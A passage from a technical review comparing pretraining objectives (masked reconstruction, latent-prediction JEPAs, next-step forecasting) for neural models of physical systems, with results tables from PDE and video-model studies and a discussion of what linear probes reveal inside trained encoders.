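These comparisons don't test transfer between systems, because each JEPA and each masked network learned only one system. A masked encoder might perform worse than a JEPA on each system separately, yet its performance might drop less when a single encoder is used for all three. We would expect this if building in fewer assumptions makes representations more general.

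### Masked targets and latent targets in one kind of network

*PDE-JEPA* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of target with better-matched networks. It trained a small transformer to predict the representations of masked blocks, whereas Qu's JEPA specifically predicts the future. The baselines were another small transformer, which reconstructed masked raw values, and an ordinary autoencoder, which reconstructed the field without masks. The transformer that reconstructed raw values had 100 passes over the data, and the one that predicted representations had 70.

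The task was to estimate the viscosity of a two-dimensional flow from a frozen encoder. Errors are scaled so that always guessing the average gives about 1.

| Frozen encoder | 10% of labels | 50% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Masked raw values | 0.046 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| Autoencoder without masks | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.021 |

Latent prediction again performed best, which makes it less likely that Qu's result was due only to the convolutional network or the short training. The masked encoder still did well, with a typical error of 5.9 per cent in the viscosity, compared with 4.1 per cent for latent prediction. The three encoders were almost equal with a tenth of the labels, and the gaps between them grew only as labels became plentiful, which is the reverse of Qu's pattern. The encoders were not fully matched, because the masked one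 divided the flow into an 8 by 8 grid and the latent one into a 16 by 16 grid. Each probe was also run only once.

All three encoders failed when the viscosity was far outside the training range. The researchers fitted a linear probe for each encoder on ordinary flows, then applied it to flows with about a hundredth of the viscosity. All three probes had a higher error than they would have had by guessing the average viscosity of the new flows every time. Good coefficient estimates within the training range are therefore weak evidence of this kind of generality.

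### From better representations to better forecasts

Tan and colleagues also used their encoder for forecasting. They trained a second network to predict how the representation changes, and a decoder to turn the predicted representation back into a field. The table compares relative errors over whole forecasts. Poseidon is a published model pretrained on forecasting, which the group fine-tuned on each system. The errors for the plain JEPA are from validation data, and the others are from test data.

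| System | Masked | Autoencoder | Poseidon | Plain JEPA | JEPA with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advection | 0.194 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| Burgers | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.128 | 0.135 | 0.043 |
| Heat | 0.373 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.081 | 0.027 |
| Waves, 1D | 0.529 | 0.400 | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.035 |
| Combined equation | 0.067 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.033 | 0.007 |
| Waves, 2D | 0.779 | 0.354 | 0.421 | 0.363 | 0.114 |
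| Flow with varying viscosity | 0.133 | 0.059 | 0.068 | 0.086 | 0.035 |
| Reacting chemicals | 0.041 | 0.073 | 0.054 | 0.081 | 0.028 |

Latent prediction gave the best viscosity estimates, but the plain JEPA forecast less accurately than the ordinary autoencoder on six of the eight systems. The researchers conclude that an informative representation is not necessarily easy to predict forward in time. They attribute part of the problem to the zigzag path the predictor has to follow. In the flow with varying viscosity, the field's direction of change turns by about 31 degrees from one step to the next, while the representation's turns by about 61 degrees.

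Their first addition is a small network that adjusts the representation so that the turns in its path match those in the field's, while keeping it close to the pretrained representation. This reduced the forecasting error on that flow from 0.086 to 0.040. The same adjustment slightly increased the error of the autoencoder, whose path was already much smoother.

The second addition builds in knowledge of how coefficients enter an equation. If q is the adjusted representation, the predictor for this flow has the form

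dq/dt = C(q) + r(ν) · D(q)

where C and D are learned and r(ν) is the viscosity rescaled. The viscosity can only strengthen or weaken one part of the motion, just as ν multiplies one term of the heat equation. This restriction matters most outside the training range:

| Forecast errors outside the training range | Waves, 2D | Flow with varying viscosity |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | 1.070 | 0.503 |
| Autoencoder | 0.610 | 0.481 |
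| Plain JEPA | 0.502 | 0.491 |
| JEPA with adjusted geometry | 0.321 | 0.397 |
| JEPA with both additions | 0.157 | 0.288 |

On the flow, the choice of pretraining objective made almost no difference, and the improvement came from the physics added afterwards. On the waves, both the objective and the added physics mattered. The plain JEPA did best of the three objectives, and the masked model did worse than a forecast of zero everywhere. In both cases, extra assumptions made the model work over a wider range of coefficients, contrary to what the argument for few assumptions implies.

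The masked model's poor forecasts are weaker evidence against masking than they seem from the tables, because the models differed in more than their objectives. The masked model's encoder had four layers, whereas the JEPA's had at least twelve. The masked model's forecasting network trained for only 10 passes over the data, compared with 50 for the JEPA's predictor and at least 200 for the decoder. The JEPA's predictor and the autoencoder's also received the true coefficients, while the masked model had to infer them from five snapshots.

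Another test suggests that this masked encoder was not working properly. The researchers used a linear probe to try to recover the current field from a compressed version of each frozen representation. On the flow, the JEPA's representation explained 99 per cent of the field's variation, while the masked encoder's explained 10 per cent. Reconstruction should favour this information, so the low figure is more likely due to a weak implementation or an unsuitable probe than to a fault in the objective.

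The masked model did well in one test outside the training range. On a flow with an external force and new viscosities, its error was 0.045, compared with 0.610 for the autoencoder and 0.560 for Poseidon, though the JEPA with both additions had a lower error of 0.011. As in Qu's study, the training settings differ between systems, which suggests that each system had its own encoder, so these results also cover new coefficients but not new equations.

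### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons changes the objective alone and then tests the encoder on several tasks and on equations it has not seen. *Strategies for Pretraining Neural Operators* comes closest on the first requirement, but it measures only forecasts. A decisive experiment would start by separating two choices that the existing studies often change together:

| | Predict raw values | Predict representations |
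|---|---|---|
| Hide random parts | Masked autoencoder | Tan's JEPA |
| Hide the future | Next-step prediction | Qu's JEPA |

Qu's comparison changes both the target and the direction in this table, so it can't separate their effects. Tan's comparison of viscosity estimates stays in the top row and isolates the effect of the target fairly well. Training the same encoder under all four conditions in the table would show whether masking helps because of what it hides, and whether the answer depends on the target. Invariance training would be a fifth condition, run once with crops alone and once with the symmetries of the equations, to measure the benefits and drawbacks of adding that physics.

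Every objective should receive the same number of snapshots. *Tadpole* (2026) argues for reconstruction because one state can lead to very different futures, depending on the equation, the boundaries and the coefficients, while reconstructing the state requires only knowledge of what solutions look like. That is a fair objection to forecasting from a single snapshot, though it is much weaker when the network receives a short history, from which it can infer ν. But reconstructing single snapshots doesn't require the network to learn the coefficients, since one snapshot of a sine wave on a ring looks the same in copper and in steel.

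The researchers should pretrain on a mix of several equations and repeat the experiment, leaving out a different equation each time. One held-out equation is not enough, because it may resemble the others, as advection resembles a boosted KdV-Burgers wave. For each held-out equation, they would test the encoder, both frozen and after fine-tuning, on at least three tasks: estimating coefficients, forecasting, and sharpening coarse fields. These tests would include new boundary conditions and coefficients outside the training range.

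*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that a mask that leaves the snapshots before and after a hidden one visible trains a network to interpolate, and that a forecasting model then needs further training with the future hidden. If only the next-step encoder has had that training, a forecasting test measures practice at forecasting as much as the quality of the representation. Giving all the encoders the same short period of training on forecasts would reduce the problem.

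The researchers should match computation by processor time rather than by passes over the data, because each pass takes less time with masking. They should also compare the encoders at several training lengths, in case masking only learns more slowly. They should make the same number of tuning attempts for each objective, including the masking ratio for one and the time gap for another, and tune on equations that are not used in the final test.

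The experiment needs an untrained control, a network trained from scratch on the same labels, and an encoder pretrained to estimate the known coefficients of all the simulations. If this last encoder transfers best, there is little reason to pretrain without labels on simulated data, though doing so may still help on laboratory recordings.

The experiment is computationally feasible, and computation is not the main obstacle to it. Zhou and Barati Farimani's two-dimensional encoder took 24 hours to train. At that rate, testing five objectives on two architectures with five repeats would take about 1,200 processor-hours, and doing so with each of four equations left out in turn would take about 4,800. Tan and colleagues used about 9,000 for their study. Larger encoders and tuning would add to the total.

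Next-step prediction may well be best at forecasting, and latent prediction at estimating coefficients, but masking could still learn the most general representations if it came a close second at both. The most informative figure would therefore be the largest gap between each encoder and the best encoder for a given test, across all tasks and held-out equations. If masking is more general, its largest gap should be smaller than the other encoders', and its disadvantage should shrink as the tests move further from the pretraining data.

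## Next-step models trained on many physical systems

Most groups that build large physics models pretrain them with next-step prediction. The final version of *Multiple Physics Pretraining for Spatiotemporal Surrogate Models* (MPP; McCabe, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason, which is that "next-step prediction is often a primary goal" when modeling systems that change in time, so it is a natural way to pretrain. It also needs no labels, since every simulation supplies the targets. *UniFluids* (2026) describes most existing large models as next-step or short-window predictors and warns that their errors build up over long forecasts.

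Some researchers who build next-step models also want few built-in assumptions. Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, want a forecasting model to "use little implicit bias to remain as general as possible". A preference for few assumptions therefore doesn't determine whether to train a model by masking or by next-step prediction.

### How MPP combines different systems

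A fluid simulation may record velocity and pressure, while a chemical one records two concentrations on a completely different scale. MPP first rescales each field, subtracting its mean over the input snapshots and dividing by its standard deviation. It then multiplies each field by a learned vector and adds the results at every point:

e(x, t) = u(x, t) e_u + v(x, t) e_v + p(x, t) e_p

Here u and v are the two components of the velocity and p is the pressure. A chemical system uses different vectors, but their sum has the same dimension, so one transformer can process both systems. To predict the next velocity, the model takes the inner product of its output at each point with another learned vector and undoes the rescaling. If a new system has a field that wasn't in the training data, the researchers add a vector for it. They tell the model when a boundary is periodic, but it has to infer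 all other boundary conditions and the coefficients from the snapshots.

Training on many systems works only with careful balancing between them. When McCabe and colleagues removed the rescaling of both the fields and the loss, the relative error on slow compressible flow rose from 0.017 to 1.59, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere.

With this balancing, one network of 116 million parameters learned four families of equations at once. On slow compressible flow, its error was lower than that of the same design trained on that system alone (0.017 against 0.026). On shallow water, its error was about five times that of the single-system network (0.0024 against 0.0005) until the researchers fine-tuned it.

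### Transfer to new flows and to unknown parameters

McCabe and colleagues began with a small test of whether equations share parts that a network can reuse. They pretrained a transformer on 100,000 simulations of pure advection and 100,000 of pure diffusion, then fine-tuned it on systems that combine both. The pretrained network needed far fewer examples than one trained from scratch.

In a harder test, MPP was pretrained without any compressible flow, then fine-tuned on two kinds of it: a smooth flow at a tenth of the speed of sound and a turbulent flow at about the speed of sound. Both included pressure, a field absent from the pretraining data. With 100 simulations of the turbulent flow, MPP's error one step ahead was 0.060, against 0.098 for the better of two VideoMAE models, which are masked autoencoders pretrained on videos of people. Over five steps the lead was smaller, at 0.115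 against 0.142. MPP also clearly beat training from scratch.

VideoMAE is the only masked model in the study, and it differs from MPP in pretraining data as well as objective, so we can learn little about masking from MPP's lead. The researchers also fine-tuned every weight, because freezing part of the network made the results noticeably worse. The experiment therefore shows that next-step pretraining is a good starting point for fine-tuning on new flows, but it doesn't show that the frozen representation is general.

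The results are weaker for reading out parameters. McCabe and colleagues trained the network to estimate two unknown quantities from a film of a flow, with 1,000 labelled examples of each:

| Training | Error, external force | Error, buoyancy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained with MPP | 0.20 | 0.078 |
| From scratch | 0.43 | 0.077 |
| Symmetry-based encoder of Mialon and colleagues | not tested | 0.062 |
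| Always guessing the average | 1.00 | 0.088 |

Pretraining halved the error for the force but did not improve the buoyancy estimate. The force is a field with a value at every point, like the snapshots the model learned to predict, while buoyancy is a single number. The first version of *Multiple Physics Pretraining for Physical Surrogate Models* concluded that the model had "no visible advantages for scalar prediction". The final version suggests that predicting whole fields may be poor preparation for estimating single numbers, or that averaging the representation over space loses information needed for the estimate.

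Two other differences could explain the result. MPP had pretrained on the dataset used for the force, but not on the one used for the buoyancy, whereas Mialon and colleagues had pretrained their encoder on the equation they tested. MPP's rescaling also hides the fluid's speed, which is a useful clue to the buoyancy, though the network trained from scratch lacked that clue too. In the comparison by Qu and colleagues, MPP estimated coefficients better than a masked network on two of three flows, so next-step training doesn't always do badly at this.

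### Larger models since MPP

*POSEIDON* (Herde, Raonić and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model of the same name. Wiesner and colleagues followed with GPhyT, and the collaboration behind MPP built Walrus. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald independently studied Walrus in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining data | Parameters, largest version | Input snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPP | 4 families of equations | 409 million | 16 |
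| Poseidon | 2 equations in 6 set-ups | 629 million | 1 |
| GPhyT | 7 datasets of flow and heat | 385 million | 4 |
| Walrus | 19 physical scenarios | 1.3 billion | 6 in the outside study |

Newer models are not always larger. *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026) further trains six pretrained models, including a version of PDE-Transformer with 33 million parameters that was pretrained on 16 equations.

Poseidon takes one snapshot and a time gap and predicts the state after that gap, instead of always predicting the next snapshot. A trajectory of 11 snapshots gives 66 training pairs, because the researchers pair each snapshot with itself and with every later one. The long gaps should help, since they made errors in the travelling wave's speed much easier to detect. But a single snapshot of that wave doesn't show its speed, so Poseidon can't infer a hidden coefficient from motion. It has to receive the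 coefficient as an extra field or learn it during fine-tuning.

Even so, Poseidon has some of the best published results with few examples. Herde and colleagues fine-tuned it on 15 tasks, nine of which involved equations absent from pretraining. On the median task, it needed 20 examples to match a Fourier neural operator trained from scratch on 1,024. Part of that gain may come from Poseidon's different architecture rather than its pretraining. All of its pretraining data had periodic boundaries. *PDE foundation models are skillful AI weather emulators for the Martian atmosphere* (2026), which adapts Poseidon to weather on Mars, reports that it copes well with other boundaries after fine-tuning.

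Poseidon did less well on problems less like fluids. *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (2026) fine-tuned Poseidon and another pretrained model, MORPH, to predict the final state of materials under shock or fracture. MORPH was more accurate on the shocks, and Poseidon was slightly better on the fractures. Pretraining could help when training examples were scarce, but the benefit shrank as they became plentiful. The study concludes that pretraining mainly on fluids may not be enough for such problems.

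Larger models do not reliably perform better. In a benchmark of MPP, Poseidon, GPhyT, MORPH and DPOT by Chu and colleagues, a larger pretrained version did worse than the smallest one in a quarter of the comparisons. Walrus also makes systematic errors on a system from its own training data. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald compared its one-step forecasts of a shear flow with the solver's output. The two looked the same, but the forecasts had too little structure at medium scales and too much at small ones.

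### Forecasting new systems without fine-tuning

Wiesner and colleagues gave GPhyT the hardest of these tests, forecasting unfamiliar systems from four snapshots with no further training. To make it infer the dynamics from those snapshots, they varied the time between snapshots during pretraining and rescaled each dataset separately. On new systems, GPhyT was the only model tested whose typical error stayed below 1 for 24 steps. This is a low bar, because predicting the field's average everywhere would give an error of 1. They say that no model they tested could replace a solver.

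The GPhyT paper describes two of its test systems as completely new physics. One, supersonic flow past an obstacle, obeys the same Euler equations as one of the pretraining datasets, but with a new speed and geometry. The other, a layer of hot gas mixing with cold gas, adds a single cooling term to those equations. GPhyT's results are therefore good evidence of generalisation to new boundaries and flow conditions, but much weaker evidence of generalisation to new equations.

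GPhyT also has more physics built in than its description suggests. The network receives each field's spatial and temporal derivatives and predicts a rate of change, which a simple numerical integrator uses to compute the next state. Without the derivatives, errors on long forecasts of familiar systems rose almost tenfold. Predicting the next state directly also performed substantially worse.

These reports show that next-step pretraining transfers to new flows and, after fine-tuning, to some new equations. They can't show that masking would do worse, because none of the MPP, Poseidon and GPhyT studies pretrained a masked model on the same simulations. The data, size, architecture and length of history also differ between the models.

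Architecture alone can make a large difference. Wiesner and colleagues retrained the MPP, Poseidon and DPOT designs on GPhyT's data, training each to predict the next snapshot. GPhyT's error was about a seventh of DPOT's, the next lowest, and an ordinary U-Net beat both MPP and Poseidon. If designs trained on the same task and data can differ this much, the success of a large next-step model is weak evidence about its training objective.

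### An accurate forecaster that did not learn Newton's law

The main objection to next-step prediction is that a network can forecast well without learning the law behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on planet positions from ten million simulated solar systems. Its forecasts explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in new orbits.

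To find out whether it had taken on Newtonian mechanics, they measured its inductive bias directly. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, together called the state, determine everything that happens next. A network that has learned this should treat two orbits alike when their states are alike, even on an unfamiliar task. The test has three steps:

1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, and label a small set of orbits with it.
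2. Fine-tune the network on those labels and record its predictions for other orbits.
3. Repeat with 100 invented quantities and compare the predictions for pairs of orbits.

If m_D(x) is the prediction for orbit x after fine-tuning on dataset D, the similarity of two orbits is

I(x, x′) = −average over D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²

The researchers compared these values with those of a model that received the true state. This test shows whether the network relies on a quantity when it learns something new, while an ordinary probe shows only that a representation contains the quantity.

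The transformer did badly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, the experiment that produced the wrong formula mentioned earlier. The same search gave a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't depend on distance. The model that received the true state gave the correct law every time.

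That comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Jupiter, for example, moves the sun by about 0.005 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), while the position bins in the data were 0.014 AU wide. The transformer therefore had little chance of inferring the planets' masses, which the other model was given. The missing masses can't fully explain the transformer's poor force predictions, because they were also poor within our own solar system, where fine-tuning included some of the true forces.

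### Adding simple biases to the orbit model

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) kept next-step prediction but changed other parts of the set-up, starting with the bins. Vafa's transformer treated its 7,000 bins per coordinate as unrelated symbols and had to learn from data which ones were neighbours. A linear probe on the learned symbols recovered only 86 per cent of the variation in true position. In a simpler test on sine waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

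Rounding positions to bins may also hide the effect of gravity from one step to the next in the half of the data with weekly steps. By a rough calculation, the sun's gravity bends the Earth's path by about 0.0145 AU in a week, which is the width of one bin, and Jupiter's by about a twenty-seventh of that. When rounding hides the effect, the network has to use a long stretch of the orbit instead.

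Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. Small errors then grew until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the input positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With both changes, it forecast better than the version with bins.

It still didn't compute forces unless they also shortened its history. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a linear probe could recover from the network:

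| Positions the network receives | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

With 100 positions, the network apparently fits an ellipse to the past orbit and continues along it, as Kepler might have done. With two, it can't fit an ellipse and has to work out the force. For a short time step Δt, the next position is

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

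where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms are simple arithmetic on the inputs, so the acceleration is the only thing left to learn.

The network with the longer history made more accurate long forecasts, so a researcher who chose between the two by forecasting error would pick the one that represents Newton's force less well.

The success is narrower than "discovering Newton's law" implies. Every orbit in these experiments had the same central mass. If that mass varied, two positions would give the planet's velocity but not the strength of the pull, and the network would need at least a third position. This matters for PDE models, which need a history because their coefficients vary. GPhyT improved most when its input went from one snapshot to two. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes, so their results don't show whether the network would pass Vafa's test.

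### Objective, data or architecture?

It is hard to blame next-step prediction alone, since Liu's results show that a network trained this way can represent the force when the data format and history length suit the problem. Vafa's experiments suggest that architecture matters too. In one, networks learned to predict moves along a line with five positions, and the test measured whether they treated two sequences alike when both ended at the same position. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78, while a transformer trained on the same data with the same objective scored 0.48. Without pretraining, they scored 0.46 and 0.27 respectively, so next-step training had helped both.

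The training objective still affects what a network learns, however. In the board game Othello, different positions can allow exactly the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained to predict moves tended to treat such positions alike. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction was often wrong but still allowed the correct legal moves. This is good evidence for the third premise of the argument for masking, that training on a narrow task can make a network lose information other tasks need.

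Neither study trained a masked network, so the results don't show that masking would do better on physics. Its effect would probably differ between the two cases. In Othello, a hidden mid-game move has to fit the moves after it as well as those before, so filling it in may require more knowledge of the board than predicting the next move. A hidden stretch of an orbit has known positions on both sides, and fitting an ellipse through them is even easier than extending one into the future. A masked network trained on planetary data would therefore probably be under less pressure than a forecaster to learn about gravity.

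## What probes find inside trained encoders

Pretraining objectives cannot be ranked by their training losses. A masked autoencoder's loss measures errors in raw values, whereas a JEPA's measures errors in representations that the JEPA itself produces, so neither loss shows which encoder retained more about a flow. Probes make encoders comparable because the same kind of small model can be trained to predict the same quantity from any frozen encoder's output. Both Qu and colleagues and Tan and colleagues ranked objectives this way.

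A good probe score shows only that the representation contains the information, not that pretraining put it there or that it affects the network's output.

### Decodable, prominent and steerable

Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, separates three properties that researchers often treat as one:

- A quantity is *decodable* if a linear probe can read it from the representation.
- It is *prominent* if it dominates the representation's main directions, so that someone without labels could find it.
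- It is *steerable* if moving the representation along some direction changes that quantity in the decoder's output without spoiling the rest.

The heated ring shows that a quantity can be decodable without being prominent or steerable. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, a + ν and a − ν, where a is the starting height and ν the diffusion coefficient. A linear probe can recover ν exactly by taking half their difference, so ν is decodable. If a has a standard deviation of 0.5 and ν of 0.1, a accounts for about 96 per cent of the variance in the encoder's output, so ν is not prominent. If the decoder uses only the sum of the two numbers, 2a, changing their difference has no effect on the decoder's output, so ν is not steerable.

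Modgil tested for all three properties in two-dimensional fluid flow, mostly using a quantity called enstrophy. The vorticity ω at a point measures how fast the fluid there is spinning. Energy E is half the average squared speed, and enstrophy Z is half the average squared vorticity. If every eddy shrinks to half its width while the speeds stay the same, E doesn't change but Z quadruples. In a periodic flow with no outside forcing,

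dE/dt = −2νZ

where ν is now the viscosity, so enstrophy sets how fast viscosity drains the energy.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald broke down the activity in one layer of Walrus into 22,528 features and compared each with the enstrophy of a shear flow over time. The best match had a rank correlation of 0.85. But about a tenth of the features, some 2,000, also exceeded a threshold the researchers had set using shuffled data, so the correlation is weak evidence that any one of them represents enstrophy.

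### Six encoders compared

Modgil simulated decaying flow on a periodic 64-by-64 grid and built six models with the same small convolutional encoder. Modgil trained the encoder in a different way for five of them and left it untrained in the sixth, using three random starting points for each model. Modgil fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before training and ran the final test once, on simulations set aside for it.

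| Encoder | Training task | Enstrophy | Number of vortices | Rotating area | Viscosity | Prominence of enstrophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 0.727 | 0.531 | 0.456 | 0.481 | 0.514 |
| JEPA | Predict a later frame's representation | 0.930 | 0.752 | 0.507 | 0.457 | 0.356 |
| Pooled JEPA | The same, averaged over space | 0.862 | 0.637 | 0.423 | 0.317 | 0.431 |
| Pixel predictor | Predict a later frame's velocities | 0.890 | 0.521 | 0.270 | 0.710 | 0.821 |
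| Non-physical JEPA | As the JEPA, on made-up dynamics | 0.956 | 0.789 | 0.504 | 0.522 | 0.470 |
| Static | Match altered copies of one frame | 0.973 | 0.842 | 0.673 | 0.699 | 0.486 |

The last column is a correlation, and the other scores are the share of variation that a linear probe recovered. Many properties of a decaying flow decline together, so an encoder could score well just by recording the flow's age. For the first three quantities, Modgil therefore removed the part that the flow's age and type of starting condition could predict.

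The JEPA failed all three criteria for organising its representation around fluid quantities. The first required it to beat the untrained encoder by a set margin on at least three of five flow properties, one of which had to be the share of the area where rotation dominates. Modgil included this condition so that gains in quantities tied to the flow's strength couldn't be mistaken for learned geometry. The JEPA cleared the margin on three other properties but not on this one. The other two criteria required it to recover viscosity from two successive frames and to make enstrophy prominent, and it scored below the untrained encoder on both.

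Even the JEPA's gains seem to have little to do with physics. The non-physical JEPA was trained on films in which each wave in the flow faded and shifted at random rates, without following the laws of fluids. Probes still recovered enstrophy and the number of vortices more accurately from it than from the JEPA trained on real flow. The static encoder, trained without any information about time, scored best on all five flow properties. Neither comparison is perfectly matched, because the made-up films changed more slowly, which made them easier to predict, and only the static encoder was trained on shifted, rotated and reflected copies.

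The choice of quantities also favours the static encoder. None of the five flow properties depends on the position of the eddies or the orientation of the frame, and the static encoder was trained to ignore both. Its success shows that a well-chosen assumption helps with quantities for which it holds. A probe for the position of the largest eddy, applied to the encoder's full output, would probably give a different ranking.

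The viscosity scores complicate the earlier comparisons, in which latent prediction beat masked reconstruction at recovering coefficients. Here, predicting raw velocities worked much better than latent prediction, which did no better than random weights. Modgil's encoder processes one frame at a time, and little changes between two frames. If ν = 0.01 and Z/E = 10, the flow loses only 0.8 per cent of its energy from one frame to the next. The JEPA's loss was also still falling slowly when training ended. These differences could explain the conflict with Qu's result. But Modgil's untrained convolutional encoder recovered nearly half of the variation in viscosity, which adds to the suspicion that part of the lead of Qu's JEPA came from its architecture.

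None of the six encoders was a masked autoencoder, so the study can't place masking in the ranking.

### What reconstruction makes prominent

The pixel predictor's high prominence score was unexpected, so Modgil followed it up with new training runs and a new sealed test set. The main models were plain autoencoders, which reconstruct the present frame without masks or prediction. To measure prominence, Modgil used frictionless flows, in which enstrophy stays constant, and a standard calculation to find the three directions in the representation that varied least within films relative to their variation between films. The prominence score is the strongest correlation between any of these directions and enstrophy.

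| The autoencoder reconstructs | Prominence, plain | Prominence, with VICReg penalties | Linear probe, plain | Linear probe, with VICReg penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 0.860 | 0.522 | 0.862 | 0.933 |
| Vorticity | 0.799 | 0.650 | 0.806 | 0.955 |

Enstrophy had a prominence of 0.380 in the untrained encoder, so training on reconstruction makes it more prominent, even without predicting the future. This fits the theory that reconstruction favours features that account for much of the variance.

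The VICReg penalties, which keep a JEPA from collapsing, made enstrophy less prominent but easier to decode with a linear probe, so the two measures rank the encoders with and without penalties in opposite order. The penalties may have done this by spreading the information across more of the representation. However, they also made the reconstructions about 25 times worse, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

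When Modgil added the JEPA's penalties to the pixel predictor, the predictor lost about two thirds of its lead in prominence over the JEPA. The JEPA's low score may therefore come more from the penalties than from latent prediction. Modgil couldn't test this directly, because a JEPA collapses without the penalties.

What the network learns also depends on which field it reconstructs. An autoencoder that reconstructed the streamfunction, a smoother description of the same flow, had a prominence of only 0.558, and its best direction aligned more with energy. Halving an eddy's width at constant speed doubles its vorticity and halves its streamfunction, so squared error gives the eddy four times the weight if the network reconstructs vorticity and a quarter of the weight if it reconstructs the streamfunction. A masked autoencoder trained with squared error would have the same dependence, so choosing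 which field to store builds in an assumption about what matters.

### Readable directions that move nothing

In separate tests, Modgil measured steerability, which requires a decoder, by moving the representation in each of 21 trained models along its four main directions. None of the 84 directions changed the strength of the flow or the sizes of its eddies by a useful amount. Directions fitted with labels had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with eddy size, but moving along them barely changed the decoded flow. The same kind of direction in an untrained encoder had a correlation of 0.96.

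To get steerable directions, Modgil had to control how information reached the decoder. In the final design, the flow's overall strength could reach the decoder only through a small separate code, and the main pathway carried a deliberately distorted copy of the information about eddy size. Strength was steerable in all eight trained models. Eddy size was steerable in three of five new training runs, where the pass mark was four, and in none of the three models with an undistorted copy. All these models trained mainly to reconstruct the flow, so the difference in steerability came from the architecture.

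A network can spread a quantity across so many directions that a test of any one will miss it, so failure to steer along one direction doesn't prove that the network makes no use of the information. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, used videos of a rolling ball to study how V-JEPA 2 represents the direction of motion. When they moved the representation along a single probe direction, the direction of motion they read back was still more than 80 degrees from the target. When they moved it along all the several dozen probe directions they had found, the error fell below half a degree.

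Modgil's results come from one simulator, one small family of encoders and three to five training runs per design, and Modgil doesn't claim they extend to three-dimensional flow or larger models. They are best read as showing that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking.

### Two rankings of video models

The same problem appears in much larger networks. Two studies from June 2026 tested whether video models distinguish possible from impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Both included diffusion models, which learn to generate video by removing noise. As in masking, the network learns to restore a damaged input.

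In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion models scored highest when linear probes were trained to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones. They probed every layer and averaged the accuracies over layers and over two benchmarks, IntPhys and InfLevel. The diffusion model WAN reached 81.3 per cent and V-JEPA 2 reached 71.4, where chance is 50. Probes on the compressed video that the diffusion models receive as input did no better than chance, so the models' own layers had made the distinction readable. Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, likewise found that possible and impossible videos were partly separable in the middle layers of diffusion models, even when the videos were very noisy.

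Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared V-JEPA models, masked autoencoders and the diffusion model LTX-Video on two other benchmarks and found no overall winner. In IntPhys 2, a scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score as more plausible than both impossible ones, which would happen about 17 per cent of the time by guessing. In MVP, both videos in a closely matched pair must be classified correctly, which would happen 25 per cent of the time by guessing. Besides linear probes, they trained attentive probes, small transformers that can compare different moments of a clip.

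| Encoder | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE (masked) | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE v2 (masked) | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video (diffusion) | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

VideoMAE moves from last to first on IntPhys 2 when the probe changes, and LTX-Video moves from first to last on MVP.

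The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. More than half of the MVP pairs that Punzo and colleagues used come from InfLevel, one of the benchmarks behind the diffusion models' lead. With linear probes, a diffusion model comes first both on MVP and in the averages that Esmati and colleagues report. On MVP, LTX-Video loses that lead with stronger probes, which Esmati's group didn't try. Even when the probe was a small non-linear network that received only the average of each clip's features, V-JEPA scored 87.7 per cent and LTX-Video 68.6. On IntPhys 2, Esmati's group found no such lead, with every model between roughly 55 and 68 per cent accuracy. Punzo's linear probes gave a similar result there, with LTX-Video near the top but level with a masked autoencoder.

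The choice of layers accounts for some of the remaining difference. Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 was near chance on IntPhys for the first third of its layers, then jumped to between 85 and 95 per cent before declining towards the output. A network that scored 50 per cent for a third of its layers and 90 per cent for the rest would average about 77, so the early layers lower V-JEPA 2's score when results are averaged over layers. Punzo's group instead reported each model's score at the best of four layers. For LTX-Video they also tried ten noise levels at each layer, which gave it ten times as many chances to score high by luck.

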